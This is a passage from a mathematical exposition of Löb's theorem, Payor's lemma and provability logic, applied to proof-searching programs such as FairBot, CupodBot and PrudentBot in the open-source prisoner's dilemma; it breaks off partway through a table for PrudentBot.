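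PA ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

In this version, the premise and the conclusion are both sentences of arithmetic, so the implication between them can be a line in a longer PA proof. Halbach and Visser derive this implication, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, by applying Löb's theorem to it. If L is this implication, then by Löb's theorem it's enough to show that PA proves □L → L.

Suppose that L is provable and that the first half of L holds, meaning that □φ → φ is provable. We need to show that φ is provable. By inner necessitation, it is provable that □φ → φ is provable. By Distribution, combining this with the proof of L gives a proof of □φ. Combining that with the proof of □φ → φ gives a proof of φ. PA can carry out each of these steps, so it proves □L → L, and therefore L.

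This version later became the central axiom of provability logic, which studies the box without the details of Gödel numbers. The *Provability Logic* entry traces the axiom's first appearance in modal logic (the logic of notions such as necessity) to a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which didn't deal with arithmetic.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Gödel's result that a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency, known as his second incompleteness theorem, is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a contradiction, written ⊥. The premise of Löb's theorem then becomes

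PA ⊢ □⊥ → ⊥.

Since ⊥ is false, "if ⊥ is provable, then ⊥" means the same as "⊥ is not provable", which is the statement that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves this statement, then it proves ⊥ and is inconsistent.

In this case, the sentence ψ is equivalent to □ψ → ⊥, or "ψ is not provable", so it is the sentence Gödel used in 1931. Line 8 of the proof becomes □ψ → □⊥, which means that if Gödel's sentence has a proof, PA is inconsistent.

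In a 1933 paper, more than twenty years before Löb's theorem, Gödel remarked that a theory containing arithmetic cannot prove "if p is provable, then p" for every p. Halbach and Visser quote his reason, which is that when p is the false sentence 0 ≠ 0, the conditional implies the theory's consistency. Löb's theorem shows exactly which of these conditionals PA cannot prove, namely those where it cannot prove p.

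Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's, provided that Gödel's theorem is proved without Löb's theorem and covers theories slightly larger than PA. Suppose again that PA proves □φ → φ, and add the axiom not-φ to PA. The enlarged theory proves that PA doesn't prove φ, since otherwise φ would hold. If PA doesn't prove φ, then the enlarged theory is consistent, because a contradiction derived from not-φ would give a PA proof of φ. The enlarged theory can also prove this implication, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent. This means that adding not-φ to PA leads to a contradiction, so PA proves φ.

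### Curry's paradox

The sentence ψ, "if this sentence is provable, then φ", resembles the ordinary-language sentence C, "If this sentence is true, then all numbers are prime", which leads to a false conclusion. Suppose that C is true. Then the conditional it states holds and its condition is met, so all numbers are prime. We have shown that if C is true, then all numbers are prime. This is what C states, so C is true, and therefore all numbers are prime.

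The same argument would work for any other conclusion. Logicians call it Curry's paradox after Haskell Curry, who published a version about properties in 1942. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) credits Peter Geach and Löb, both writing in 1955, with the first versions that need only the notion of truth. Löb added his at the suggestion of the journal's referee, who had noticed that the proof's method also produces a paradox. He observed that, unlike the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"), it doesn't use the word "not". So, as Geach argued, a new theory of negation can't resolve it.

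Gödel started with a paradox about truth and obtained a theorem by replacing truth with provability. Löb's theorem came before the related paradox, a reversal that Johan van Benthem calls a "strange anti-parallel" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Curry's Paradox*).

The two arguments run side by side until they reach the conclusion φ. In the table, T(C) means "C is true".

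| | Curry's paradox | Löb's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Self-referential sentence | C ↔ (T(C) → φ) | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) |
| What we can derive from it | T(C) → φ | □ψ → □φ |
| What we still need to reach φ | Nothing | □φ → φ |
| Result | Every φ | Only those φ for which PA proves □φ → φ |

The arguments differ in the second row, where Curry's paradox infers C from "C is true" and then gets φ from the two together. PA cannot in general infer ψ from "ψ is provable". It can only infer that other sentences are provable, ending with φ. Getting from □φ to φ requires □φ → φ, the hypothesis of Löb's theorem. If PA proved this conditional for every φ, it would prove every φ, as in Curry's paradox. If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove the conditional for every φ, so no paradox arises.

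Two principles are enough to make a theory prove every sentence. Suppose a theory has a predicate K, for "knowable" or "provable by any means", such that it proves K(A) → A for every sentence A and also proves K(A) whenever it proves A. For any sentence φ, take a sentence γ that the theory proves equivalent to K(γ) → φ. By the first principle, K(γ) implies γ, and therefore implies K(γ) → φ. Together with K(γ), this gives φ. The theory therefore proves K(γ) → φ, and hence γ. By the second principle it proves K(γ), and so it proves φ. Philosophers call this the paradox of the Knower. Provability in PA satisfies the second principle, called Necessitation, so if PA is consistent, the first must fail for some sentences.

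PA has no sentence corresponding to C, because Tarski showed that arithmetic has no formula for "true", although it does have one for "provable in PA".

### Priest's objection

Priest is dissatisfied with the comparison with Curry's paradox. The usual response to the paradox is to deny that "A is true if and only if A" holds for every sentence A. But the conditionals □φ → φ are all true, even though PA can't prove them all. Priest thinks that they follow from the meaning of "prove", which is something like "establish". He argues that because an axiom system is meant to capture the truths of its subject, we should expect there to be one for arithmetic that proves all of these conditionals.

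In such a system, the proof of Löb's theorem would have to break down somewhere, or else every sentence would be provable. Priest considers two steps that could fail, contraction and modus ponens. Contraction is the inference from "if A, then if A then B" to "if A, then B". The proof uses it to reach line 8, where □ψ serves twice as an assumption. Priest finds giving up modus ponens more promising, because there are theories of arithmetic without it that prove every arithmetical truth. These theories are inconsistent, but in their logic a contradiction doesn't imply everything. Priest considers Henkin's question, whether Henkin's sentence is provable, still open for these theories.

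This is a proposal for a different logic, and it doesn't cast doubt on Löb's theorem for PA, whose logic includes both contraction and modus ponens. The proposal also depends on reading "provable" as "established", whereas FairBot uses formal provability. The *Provability Logic* entry distinguishes the two notions and calls comparing their strength misguided, because formal provability is a precisely defined property of sentences relative to fixed axioms and rules.

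### Löb's answer to Henkin

Henkin's sentence H satisfies PA ⊢ H ↔ □H. In particular, PA proves □H → H, which is the premise of Löb's theorem with H for φ. So PA proves H, and H is therefore true.

Löb's argument proves H using a second self-referential sentence, "if this sentence is provable, then H". Inspecting H alone doesn't show how a proof might begin, because H is equivalent only to its own provability.

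H is provable however one assigns Gödel numbers or constructs H, as long as the formula for provability satisfies the three conditions. Every sentence that is provably equivalent to its own provability is provable, so all such sentences are provably equivalent to one another and to 0 = 0. Halbach and Visser regard this uniformity as exceptional, and compare H with sentences that state their own truth, in a restricted sense of truth that arithmetic can define. Whether such a sentence is provable, refutable or neither depends on details such as the coding.

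An earlier draft of Löb's paper proved the result only for Henkin's sentence. The referee suggested the general theorem, which requires only □φ → φ, not the full equivalence □φ ↔ φ. Visser later asked Kreisel who the referee was. Kreisel said it must have been Henkin, and Henkin confirmed this. The argument that FairBot and GroundedFairBot cooperate supplies only □φ → φ, so it needs the general theorem.

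## From Löb's theorem to mutual cooperation

Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots with the same text play C against each other. Let A be the sentence "FairBot plays C against FairBot". If a proof of A exists, FairBot finds it and plays C. PA proves this implication, □A → A, from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A.

A proof of A therefore exists, and since FairBot searches for exactly this proof, it finds it and plays C. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same argument but assumes that the theory is sound to get from the proof of A to cooperation. Soundness matters when FairBot meets a defector, but it is unnecessary here because FairBot plays C whenever a proof exists, whether or not PA's theorems are true in general.

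### What PA learns from the code

The first step, □A → A, describes what FairBot does if a proof of A exists, without assuming that one does. FairBot searches through all texts in order of length, so only finitely many texts come before any given proof. If there is a proof of A, the search eventually reaches one, the checker accepts it, and the next instruction returns C. PA can prove each of these facts about the code without settling whether the search succeeds. In the model where players are formulas, □A → A is one half of FairBot's definition.

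Levine remarks that the apparent regress gives no starting point for an actual proof. The conditional □A → A is a starting point, because PA can prove it from the code alone.

### Two separate programs

The short proof uses one sentence for both moves, which hides how each program's move depends on the other's. Barasz and colleagues call it a "tidy logical accident" that the two players are the same, and they give a second proof that doesn't rely on it. Let A be "F₁ plays C against F₂" and B be "F₂ plays C against F₁", and write A ∧ B for "A and B". The second proof applies Löb's theorem to A ∧ B. We can't apply the theorem directly to A, because F₁'s code gives □B → A and F₂'s code gives □A → B, but neither gives □A → A. PA proves every line of the second proof.

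| Line | Sentence | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B | F₂'s code: F₂ plays C if it finds a proof that F₁ plays C |
| 2 | □B → A | F₁'s code: F₁ plays C if it finds a proof that F₂ plays C |
| 3 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | A proof of A ∧ B becomes a proof of A, or of B, by adding a line |
| 5 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem, from line 5 |

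Barasz and colleagues label line 4 a tautology, but its proof also uses properties of the box. "If A ∧ B, then A" is a tautology, so PA proves it. By Necessitation, PA proves that this conditional is provable, and by Distribution it proves □(A ∧ B) → □A. The same argument with B gives □(A ∧ B) → □B.

Adding one line to the proof of A ∧ B gives a proof of B, which F₁ is looking for, and adding a different line gives a proof of A, which F₂ is looking for. Both programs therefore play C.

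It is also possible to apply Löb's theorem to A alone, by going once around the circle. If A is provable, then by inner necessitation it is provable that A is provable. PA also proves line 1, so B is then provable, and by line 2 F₁ plays C. In symbols, PA proves

□A → □□A → □B → A,

where each arrow leads from one sentence to the next. This chain gives □A → A, and Löb's theorem gives A. Using A ∧ B avoids the trip around the circle, because a proof of A ∧ B contains what both programs need.

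Both versions use the fact that FairBot plays C *if* it finds a proof, but not that it plays C *only if* it finds one. The result therefore also covers programs that sometimes cooperate for other reasons, such as GroundedFairBot. The "only if" condition protects FairBot from defectors.

The argument also works with more than two players. Suppose that each of several programs plays C if it finds a proof that all the others play C, and let M be the sentence "every program plays C". If M has a proof, each program can find the proof it needs, so PA proves □M → M and therefore, by Löb's theorem, M. No program runs another, so this avoids the simulations that can multiply forever when three programs run one another. Barasz and colleagues add that FairBots still cooperate when they are written in different languages or search for proofs in different theories, even ones that contradict each other.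 This holds if both theories contain a common theory, such as PA, that satisfies Löb's theorem and can prove that both contain it.

### The proof that the programs find

Line 6 of the table relies on Löb's theorem, but a program that searches for PA proofs needs the proof itself. We get this proof by substituting A ∧ B for φ in the proof of Löb's theorem. The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence ψ that means "If this sentence is provable, then both FairBots play C."

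| Line | Sentence | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → (A ∧ B)) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □ψ → □(□ψ → (A ∧ B)) | Necessitation and Distribution, from line 1 |
| 3 | □ψ → □□ψ | Inner necessitation |
| 4 | □ψ → □(A ∧ B) | Distribution, from lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | The code of the two FairBots |
| 6 | □ψ → (A ∧ B) | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | ψ | Lines 1 and 6 |
| 8 | □ψ | Necessitation, from line 7 |
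| 9 | A ∧ B | Modus ponens, from lines 6 and 8 |

If PA proves ψ, it also proves that both FairBots play C. Each FairBot would then find the proof it needs and play C. So if ψ is provable, both play C. This is what ψ states, so PA proves ψ and therefore also proves that both play C.

Only line 5 has anything to do with the game.

The table abbreviates the actual proof. Necessitation, which takes us from ψ to □ψ, is not one of PA's own rules, so a complete PA proof must derive □ψ another way. Lines 1 to 7, written out in full, form a finite text with some Gödel number n. The proof then continues with a long but routine calculation showing that n encodes a correct proof of ψ, and line 8 follows.

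So the proof contains the Gödel number of its own first part and a verification of that part. It does not have to contain a copy of the whole proof, which would be impossible. The sentences in the table never have more than two nested boxes, so there is no endless nesting of proofs within proofs either.

### Does one program have to go first?

Someone who accepts each line of the proof may still feel that one of the programs has to cooperate first. If F₁ and F₂ each wait for evidence about the other, it seems that neither can ever get any.

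This isn't a problem because the evidence is a proof, not an observation of the other program's move. A proof is a text that follows certain rules, and the code of the two programs determines which texts are PA proofs about them, even before either program has run. F₁ goes through texts until it reaches a proof of B, without waiting for F₂ to do anything. F₁ could run on Monday and F₂ on Friday, on computers with no connection between them, and both would still find their proofs.

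Critch and colleagues emphasise the word "first" when they describe the circularity for CupodBot, which can return D only if it *first* finds a proof that it will return D. Within a single run, the search does come before the output. But the proof uses the conditional in line 5, which is true of the code before any run begins, and doesn't need the output as a premise. Similarly, PA's proof that CooperateBot plays C does not depend on CooperateBot having played.

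FairBot is unusual because, in the middle of a run, it finds a correct proof of how that run will end, and finding the proof makes the run end that way. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls such a hypothesis about how the run will end self-fulfilling. When FairBot plays CooperateBot, we can tell whether the sentence it tries to prove is true without considering FairBot's search, but when it plays another FairBot, the truth of the sentence depends on whether a search succeeds, so we need Löb's theorem.

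### Two CupodBots defect

The proof uses only one fact about C, that FairBot plays it when it finds a proof. CupodBot is FairBot with C and D swapped.

Take two CupodBots, G₁ and G₂. Let A′ be "G₁ plays D against G₂" and B′ be "G₂ plays D against G₁". Their code gives

□A′ → B′

□B′ → A′

These have the same form as lines 1 and 2 for two FairBots, so the remaining lines follow unchanged, and PA proves A′ ∧ B′. The self-referential sentence now means "If this sentence is provable, then both CupodBots play D." Each CupodBot finds a proof that the other defects, so both defect and earn 1 point each. If neither had found a proof, both would have played C and earned 2 points each.

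A programmer who wanted to give opponents the benefit of the doubt might well choose CupodBot over FairBot, but CupodBot does worse against a copy of itself than FairBot does.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general theorem about this symmetry. They add two symbols to the language of PA, one for each move, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof gives another correct proof of the same length. Swapping C and D in both programs' source code, including the sentences they try to prove, therefore swaps their moves.

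FairBot becomes CupodBot under this swap. So if two FairBots with a given search limit play (C,C), two CupodBots with the same limit play (D,D). If the limit is too small for the FairBots to find their proof, they play (D,D) by default, and the CupodBots play (C,C).

Löb's theorem thus leads the programs to whichever move each makes upon finding a proof that the other makes it. Barasz and colleagues attribute the asymmetry between mutual cooperation and mutual defection to the fact that FairBot cooperates because it finds a proof, not because it fails to find one. The forum discussion *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) raises a similar concern about beliefs. Someone who brings about an outcome merely because it seems likely may help fulfil a terrible prediction, when they could have worked to make it less likely.

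The match between the proof and the move is essential. Consider a program that tries to take advantage of others by playing D if it finds a proof that its opponent plays C, and C otherwise. For two identical copies, let A again be the sentence that the program plays C against its copy. The code now gives

A ↔ not-□A,

so A is a Gödel sentence, equivalent to its own unprovability. PA can't prove it if PA is consistent. Both searches fail, and both programs play C by default. They cooperate as two FairBots do, but neither finds a proof that the other will. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because a proof of A would make the program do the opposite of what the proof predicts.

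### Payor's lemma

There is a shorter way to prove mutual cooperation, but it requires programs that search for a different sentence. It uses a lemma by James Payor, which Andrew Critch published on LessWrong in early 2023. As Critch (2023) states it in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, for every sentence x,

if PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

The premise of Löb's theorem is □x → x. The premise of Payor's lemma is that x follows from the *provability* of that conditional, or □(□x → x) → x. Critch first assumed that x was equivalent to □(□x → x), but then noticed that the proof needs only this implication.

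*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023), a follow-up that March, explains the lemma, which has a five-line proof, using the example of a group of people. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Critch calls the group trustworthy if □x → x holds, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does cooperate. The lemma's premise is that the group cooperates if it can verify that it is trustworthy.

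| Line | Sentence | Justification | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Tautology | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Necessitation and Distribution, from line 1 | If the group verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy |
| 3 | □x → x | Line 2 and the premise | The group is trustworthy |
| 4 | □(□x → x) | Necessitation, from line 3 | The group is verifiably trustworthy |
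| 5 | x | Line 4 and the premise | The group cooperates |

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this proof needs no additional self-referential sentence ψ and doesn't use inner necessitation, □φ → □□φ. The programs are still self-referential, since each has to reason about its own move. Critch puts the length at about 6 lines, compared with about 18 for an argument that starts by proving Löb's theorem. These are lines of an abbreviated derivation in which each use of Necessitation stands for a separate calculation in PA, so the count is only a rough guide to how many symbols a program would have to search through.

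### A program for which the lemma works

The lemma applies to a program that checks whether the pair is trustworthy in Critch's sense. We can call it PayorBot:

```
PayorBot(X):
    let M be "PayorBot and X both play C against each other"
    if PA proves "if PA proves M, then M":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

When two PayorBots meet, both search for a proof of □M → M. If a proof exists, both play C, so PA proves □(□M → M) → M. By Payor's lemma, PA proves M. Critch's theorem covers three programs, and each may use its own extension of PA.

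The lemma does not apply directly to FairBot, which needs a proof that the opponent plays C. A proof of □M → M shows only that both programs would cooperate if their cooperation were provable, not that either cooperates. We could turn a proof of □M → M into a proof of M, but the general rule that this is always possible is Löb's theorem. PayorBot avoids this problem because it cooperates when it finds a proof of the weaker statement, □M → M.

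Payor (2023), in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, describes a related program for two players. Let A be the sentence that this program plays C and B the sentence that its opponent does. The program plays C if it finds a proof of □A → B, "if it is provable that this program plays C, then the opponent plays C". If the opponent is FairBot, the proof is very short:

1. FairBot's code gives □A → B.
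2. PA therefore proves □A → B, and by Necessitation it also proves □(□A → B).
3. Payor's program plays C if such a proof exists, so PA proves A.
4. By Necessitation PA proves □A, and by step 1 it proves B.

So mutual cooperation between FairBot and the modified program can be proved without Löb's theorem. Two copies of Payor's program also cooperate. If A has a proof, then so does □B → A, since a conditional follows from its consequent. The second copy searches for a proof of □B → A, so it plays C. PA therefore proves □A → B, and the rest of the argument is the same. Payor extends this construction to three players by first showing that two of them cooperate if the third's cooperation is provable.

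Payor's program closely resembles CIMCIC, which searches for a proof of A → B, without the box. CIMCIC also cooperates with FairBot, but the proof needs an extra step. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of A, so to derive B from A, PA must first prove A → □A, "if CIMCIC plays C, then its cooperation is provable". This is true because CIMCIC cooperates only after finding a proof, but it need not be true of a program that sometimes cooperates for other reasons. Payor regards the reliance on this step as a flaw, and adding the box removes it.

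### A false condition

One reader of Critch's post asked whether such programs cooperate for the wrong reason, since a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. If PA could prove that A is unprovable, it would also prove □A → B for every B, and Payor's program would then play C even against DefectBot.

Payor replied that PA can never prove that A is unprovable. Such a proof would also prove that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if PA is consistent. Against DefectBot, PA proves that B is false, so a proof of □A → B would yield a proof that A is unprovable. If PA is consistent, the program therefore finds no proof of □A → B and plays D. The proof of mutual cooperation doesn't use Löb's theorem, but this argument about DefectBot uses Gödel's theorem, which is a special case of Löb's.

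Another comment on the post shows how close the modified program is to FairBot. Suppose that it plays C *only* if it finds its proof, so that A ↔ □(□A → B). PA can then prove

A ↔ □B,

which is FairBot's defining condition. From right to left, a proof of B is also a proof of □A → B once we add a line, so the program plays C. From left to right, suppose the program plays C. Then □A → B is provable, and by inner necessitation PA can prove that it is. This makes A provable, and by inner necessitation □A is provable as well. Together with □A → B, this gives a proof of B. The modified program therefore meets the same standard as FairBot, but its code makes cooperation easier to prove.

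### Back to Löb

Payor had hoped to find a mechanism that goes beyond Löb's theorem, but while writing his post he realised that his constructions resemble it. He then used the same method to prove the theorem. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and take a sentence X with

X ↔ □(X → φ).

If X holds, then X → φ is provable. X is equivalent to a sentence that begins with a box, so by inner necessitation X is provable too. Therefore φ is provable, and by the assumption φ holds. So PA proves X → φ. By Necessitation, PA also proves □(X → φ), which is equivalent to X. It therefore proves X, and hence φ. Taking φ to be A ∧ B gives another proof that two FairBots cooperate.

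X plays the same role as □ψ in the earlier proof. Since ψ is provably equivalent to □ψ → φ, the sentence □ψ is provably equivalent to □(□ψ → φ), so □ψ satisfies the condition on X. In a later note, Payor wrote that he thought his constructions were better founded than the approach through Löb's theorem, but that he did not yet have a good explanation for this.

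## Why mutual defection is not a second solution

Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the other story, in which neither finds a proof and both defect. Let A again be "F₁ plays C against F₂" and B "F₂ plays C against F₁". The two programs satisfy

A ↔ □B

B ↔ □A.

If both programs defect, A and B are false and PA proves neither. Both sides of each condition are then false, so both conditions seem to hold, just as they do when both programs cooperate.

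The conditions on A and B follow from the programs' code, so PA proves them. A solution must therefore be a pair of sentences for which PA can prove both conditions. Using 0 = 0 for both A and B gives a solution. PA proves 0 = 0 and also proves that it is provable, so it proves that the two are equivalent. For mutual defection, we could try a contradiction, ⊥, for both, but PA would then have to prove ⊥ ↔ □⊥. This equivalence is true if PA is consistent, but proving it amounts to PA proving its own consistency, which a consistent PA can't do. When they announced their result, Barasz and colleagues likewise explained that a proof that one program cooperates leads to a proof that the other does, but that nothing similar works for defection, because the formal system can't prove that it will never derive a contradiction.

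This rules out only one candidate. Some other pair of false sentences might still satisfy the conditions, perhaps sentences that PA can neither prove nor refute. Using a simpler logic than PA makes it easier to exclude all such pairs and to find the outcome of other matches.

### Provability logic

Formulas in provability logic are built from sentence letters, ⊥ (contradiction), the usual connectives ("not", "and", "if … then") and □, and contain no numbers. The standard system is GL, named after Gödel and Löb. It adds to ordinary propositional logic Distribution and the version of Löb's theorem that PA itself proves, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Its rules are modus ponens and Necessitation. Inner necessitation, □φ → □□φ, follows from these, so it isn't needed as an axiom.

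Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL contains every general law of provability in PA. A formula is a theorem of GL exactly when PA proves all the sentences we can get by replacing its letters with sentences of arithmetic. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an explanation of how to write programs like FairBot in this logic, notes that GL is also decidable, meaning a mechanical procedure can determine whether any given formula is a theorem. No such procedure exists for PA. But GL has no quantifiers, so it can't express "for every program" or "some program".

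### Levels

The procedure relies on Kripke frames, which *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes as directed graphs of possible worlds. A formula □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world visible from there. For a match between two programs, we can replace the graph with a single line of levels, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and use one rule:

□φ is true at a level if φ is true at every lower level.

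The other connectives work as usual within each level.

Level 0 has no levels below it, so every sentence that begins with a box is true there. This includes □⊥, so level 0 describes a hypothetical situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At level 1, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at level 0, but □□⊥ is true because □⊥ is true at level 0. At this level PA is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent. At level 2, □□⊥ is also false, and each further level makes one more sentence in the series □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥, … false.

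If a sentence about a match is true at every level, PA proves it. If it is true from some level upwards and PA is sound, it is actually true. The second claim holds because □φ is true at level 0 and stays true unless φ is false at some level, in which case □φ is false at every level above the first one where φ is false. If φ is true at every level, PA proves it, so □φ is actually true. If φ is false at some level, a sound PA doesn't prove it, so □φ is actually false. At high enough levels, then, every box has its actual truth value, and so do the moves that depend on the boxes.

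Once two successive levels agree on every box in the match, all later levels are the same, so we only have to check finitely many.

The levels are neither stages in a program's run nor limits on proof search. A FairBot that can search only very short proofs finds no proof of cooperation and defects, whereas at level 0 every FairBot cooperates.

### Four matches

For two FairBots, both boxes are true at level 0, so both programs play C there. At level 1 the boxes depend only on level 0, where both programs play C, so the boxes are true again.

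| Level | □B | F₁ plays | □A | F₂ plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | True | C | True | C |
| 1 | True | C | True | C |
| 2 and above | True | C | True | C |

Both play C at every level, so PA proves A and B, as we already know from Löb's theorem.

In the remaining matches, A means that FairBot plays C and B means that its opponent plays C. FairBot's condition is always A ↔ □B. CooperateBot plays C at every level, so □B is also true at every level.

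| Level | CooperateBot plays | □B | FairBot plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | True | C |
| 1 and above | C | True | C |

Against DefectBot, B is false at every level, and FairBot's condition becomes A ↔ □⊥.

| Level | DefectBot plays | □B | FairBot plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | True | C |
| 1 | D | False | D |
| 2 and above | D | False | D |

FairBot plays D from level 1 upwards, so it actually defects. PA can't prove that it defects, because FairBot plays C at level 0 and PA can only prove statements that are true at every level.

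CupodBot is FairBot with C and D swapped, so its condition is B ↔ not-□(not-A). At level 0 every box is true, so both bots find the proofs they search for, and FairBot plays C while CupodBot plays D. At level 1 both moves change.

| Level | □B | FairBot plays | □(not-A) | CupodBot plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | True | C | True | D |
| 1 | False | D | False | C |
| 2 and above | False | D | False | C |

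FairBot plays D and gets 3 points, while CupodBot plays C and gets 0, because neither program finds a proof and each makes its default move. Duclaux and colleagues found that programs with a limited search make the same moves.

### Where mutual defection fails

If we enter D for both FairBots in every row of the table, the entries satisfy the conditions at every level except level 0. At level 1 and above, □B is false because B is false at level 0, so A ↔ □B gives D for F₁. The same holds for F₂. At level 0, however, □B is true whatever B is, so F₁ must play C.

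Defection can't start at a higher level either. Suppose there is a lowest level at which either program plays D. Both programs play C at every level below it, so both boxes are true at that level and both programs play C there, which is a contradiction. So there is no D anywhere in the table.

It may seem odd that level 0 should matter. PA is consistent, as far as anyone knows, so level 0 describes a situation that doesn't occur. But a proof in PA has to hold at every level, including those that PA can't rule out, and FairBots act on proofs. A small change to the program illustrates this:

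```
CautiousFairBot(X):
    if PA is consistent and PA proves "X(CautiousFairBot) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

No computer could check the first condition, that PA is consistent, but a program written as an arithmetical formula can include it. Since PA is consistent, the condition doesn't change when the program cooperates, so the program still fits FairBot's description. But at level 0, "PA is consistent" is false, so two copies of the program both play D. At level 1, there is no proof that either copy plays C, because both played D at level 0, so both play D again. The same holds at every higher level.

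| Level | Two FairBots | Two CautiousFairBots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, C | D, D |
| 1 | C, C | D, D |
| 2 and above | C, C | D, D |

The argument that neither agent finds a proof, and so both defect, is correct for two CautiousFairBots. For them, A ↔ □B is true but not provable, because it fails at level 0. A CautiousFairBot and an ordinary FairBot also end up defecting against each other. FairBot plays C only at level 0 and CautiousFairBot only at level 1, so both play D from level 2 onward.

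CautiousFairBot is the simplest member of a family that Barasz and colleagues call WaitFairBot. Each program in the family has a number K, which is 0 for CautiousFairBot, and plays D at all levels from 0 to K whatever its opponent does, just as DefectBot would. Barasz and colleagues state that every program of FairBot's general type that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot if K is large enough. By the time WaitFairBot could start to cooperate, its opponent has already responded as it would to DefectBot.

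### Exactly one solution

The tables for these matches can be filled in only one way. Every box at level 0 is true, which fixes the moves at level 0. Those moves fix the boxes at level 1, and so on. This works because every A or B on the right-hand side of a condition is inside a box, and a box depends only on lower levels. Logicians call a formula *modalised* in a letter if every occurrence of the letter is inside a box.

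The conditions on two MimicBots, which run each other and copy the result, have no boxes:

A ↔ B

B ↔ A.

No lower level determines A at level 0. At each level we can enter either C for both programs or D for both, so there are infinitely many solutions. If the second program instead does the opposite of the first, the conditions become A ↔ B and B ↔ not-A, which have no solution. Barasz and colleagues make this criticism of an approach that Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge published in 2011. In that approach, each program's move depends directly on the other's output, and the outcome is a pair of moves that fits both programs. In many interesting cases several pairs fit, or none does, so the approach doesn't determine what a computer should play.

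Boxes remove both problems. Arbital's two examples of programs in provability logic are FairBot and the program from the previous section that tries to take advantage of cooperators. When the two meet, their conditions are

A ↔ □B

B ↔ not-□A,

the same as the pair with no solution except for the boxes. The table now has exactly one solution, which takes until level 2 to settle.

| Level | □B | FairBot plays | □A | Opponent plays |
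|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | True | C | True | D |
| 1 | False | D | True | D |
| 2 | False | D | False | C |
| 3 and above | False | D | False | C |

FairBot gets 3 points and the would-be exploiter gets 0. Both programs defect at level 1, but this doesn't affect the outcome because the defection doesn't last.

Two theorems of provability logic state the general result. Let φ(p) be a formula that is modalised in p.

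- **Existence.** There is a formula ψ that doesn't contain p such that GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ).
- **Uniqueness.** If PA proves S ↔ φ(S) and also T ↔ φ(T) for two sentences S and T, then it proves S ↔ T.

Such a ψ is called a *fixed point* of φ because substituting it into φ gives a formula equivalent to ψ. If φ contains other letters, ψ may contain them too.

We can read the fixed point for each match off the table. □⊥ is true only at level 0, □□⊥ only at levels 0 and 1, and so on, so these sentences can describe any column that eventually stops changing. In the match with CupodBot, A is true at level 0 and false above, so it is equivalent to □⊥. PA therefore proves that FairBot cooperates with CupodBot if and only if PA is inconsistent. In the last match, B is false at levels 0 and 1 and true from level 2, so it is equivalent to not-□□⊥.

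Uniqueness follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose that PA proves the two FairBots' conditions for A and B, and also for another pair of sentences, P and Q:

P ↔ □Q

Q ↔ □P.

Let U be the sentence "A ↔ P and B ↔ Q", which states that the two solutions agree. If U has a proof, then B and Q are provably equivalent, so □B ↔ □Q by Distribution, and A ↔ P by the conditions. Likewise, □A ↔ □P, so B ↔ Q. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □U → U and, by Löb's theorem, U.

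We can take 0 = 0 for both P and Q, since that pair satisfies the conditions. PA then proves that A and B are each equivalent to 0 = 0, which excludes every false solution, including any made of sentences that PA can neither prove nor refute. The argument doesn't work for two MimicBots, because their conditions don't let us derive U from "U is provable".

Uniqueness does not favor C over D. Two CupodBots play D at every level, and mutual cooperation is not a solution for them.

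### Programs that consult other matches

Barasz and colleagues apply these theorems to a class of programs they call modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what is provable about how its opponent plays against that agent and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents, meaning agents of lower rank. An agent of rank 0 considers only how the opponent plays against that agent. An agent of rank k may also refer to agents of lower rank, so the chain of references always ends. CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and CupodBot all have rank 0.

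PrudentBot, the variant of FairBot that defects against CooperateBot, has a higher rank because it refers to DefectBot. It plays C if PA proves that its opponent plays C against it and PA+1 proves that the opponent plays D against DefectBot. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, so the second condition is

□(if PA is consistent, then the opponent plays D against DefectBot).

To fill in the table for PrudentBot, we first work out how its opponent plays against DefectBot. If the opponent is CooperateBot, it plays C at every level, so the sentence inside the box is true only at level 0, where the statement "PA is consistent" is false.

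| Level | First condition | Second condition | PrudentBot plays against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | True | True | C |
| 1 | True | True | C |
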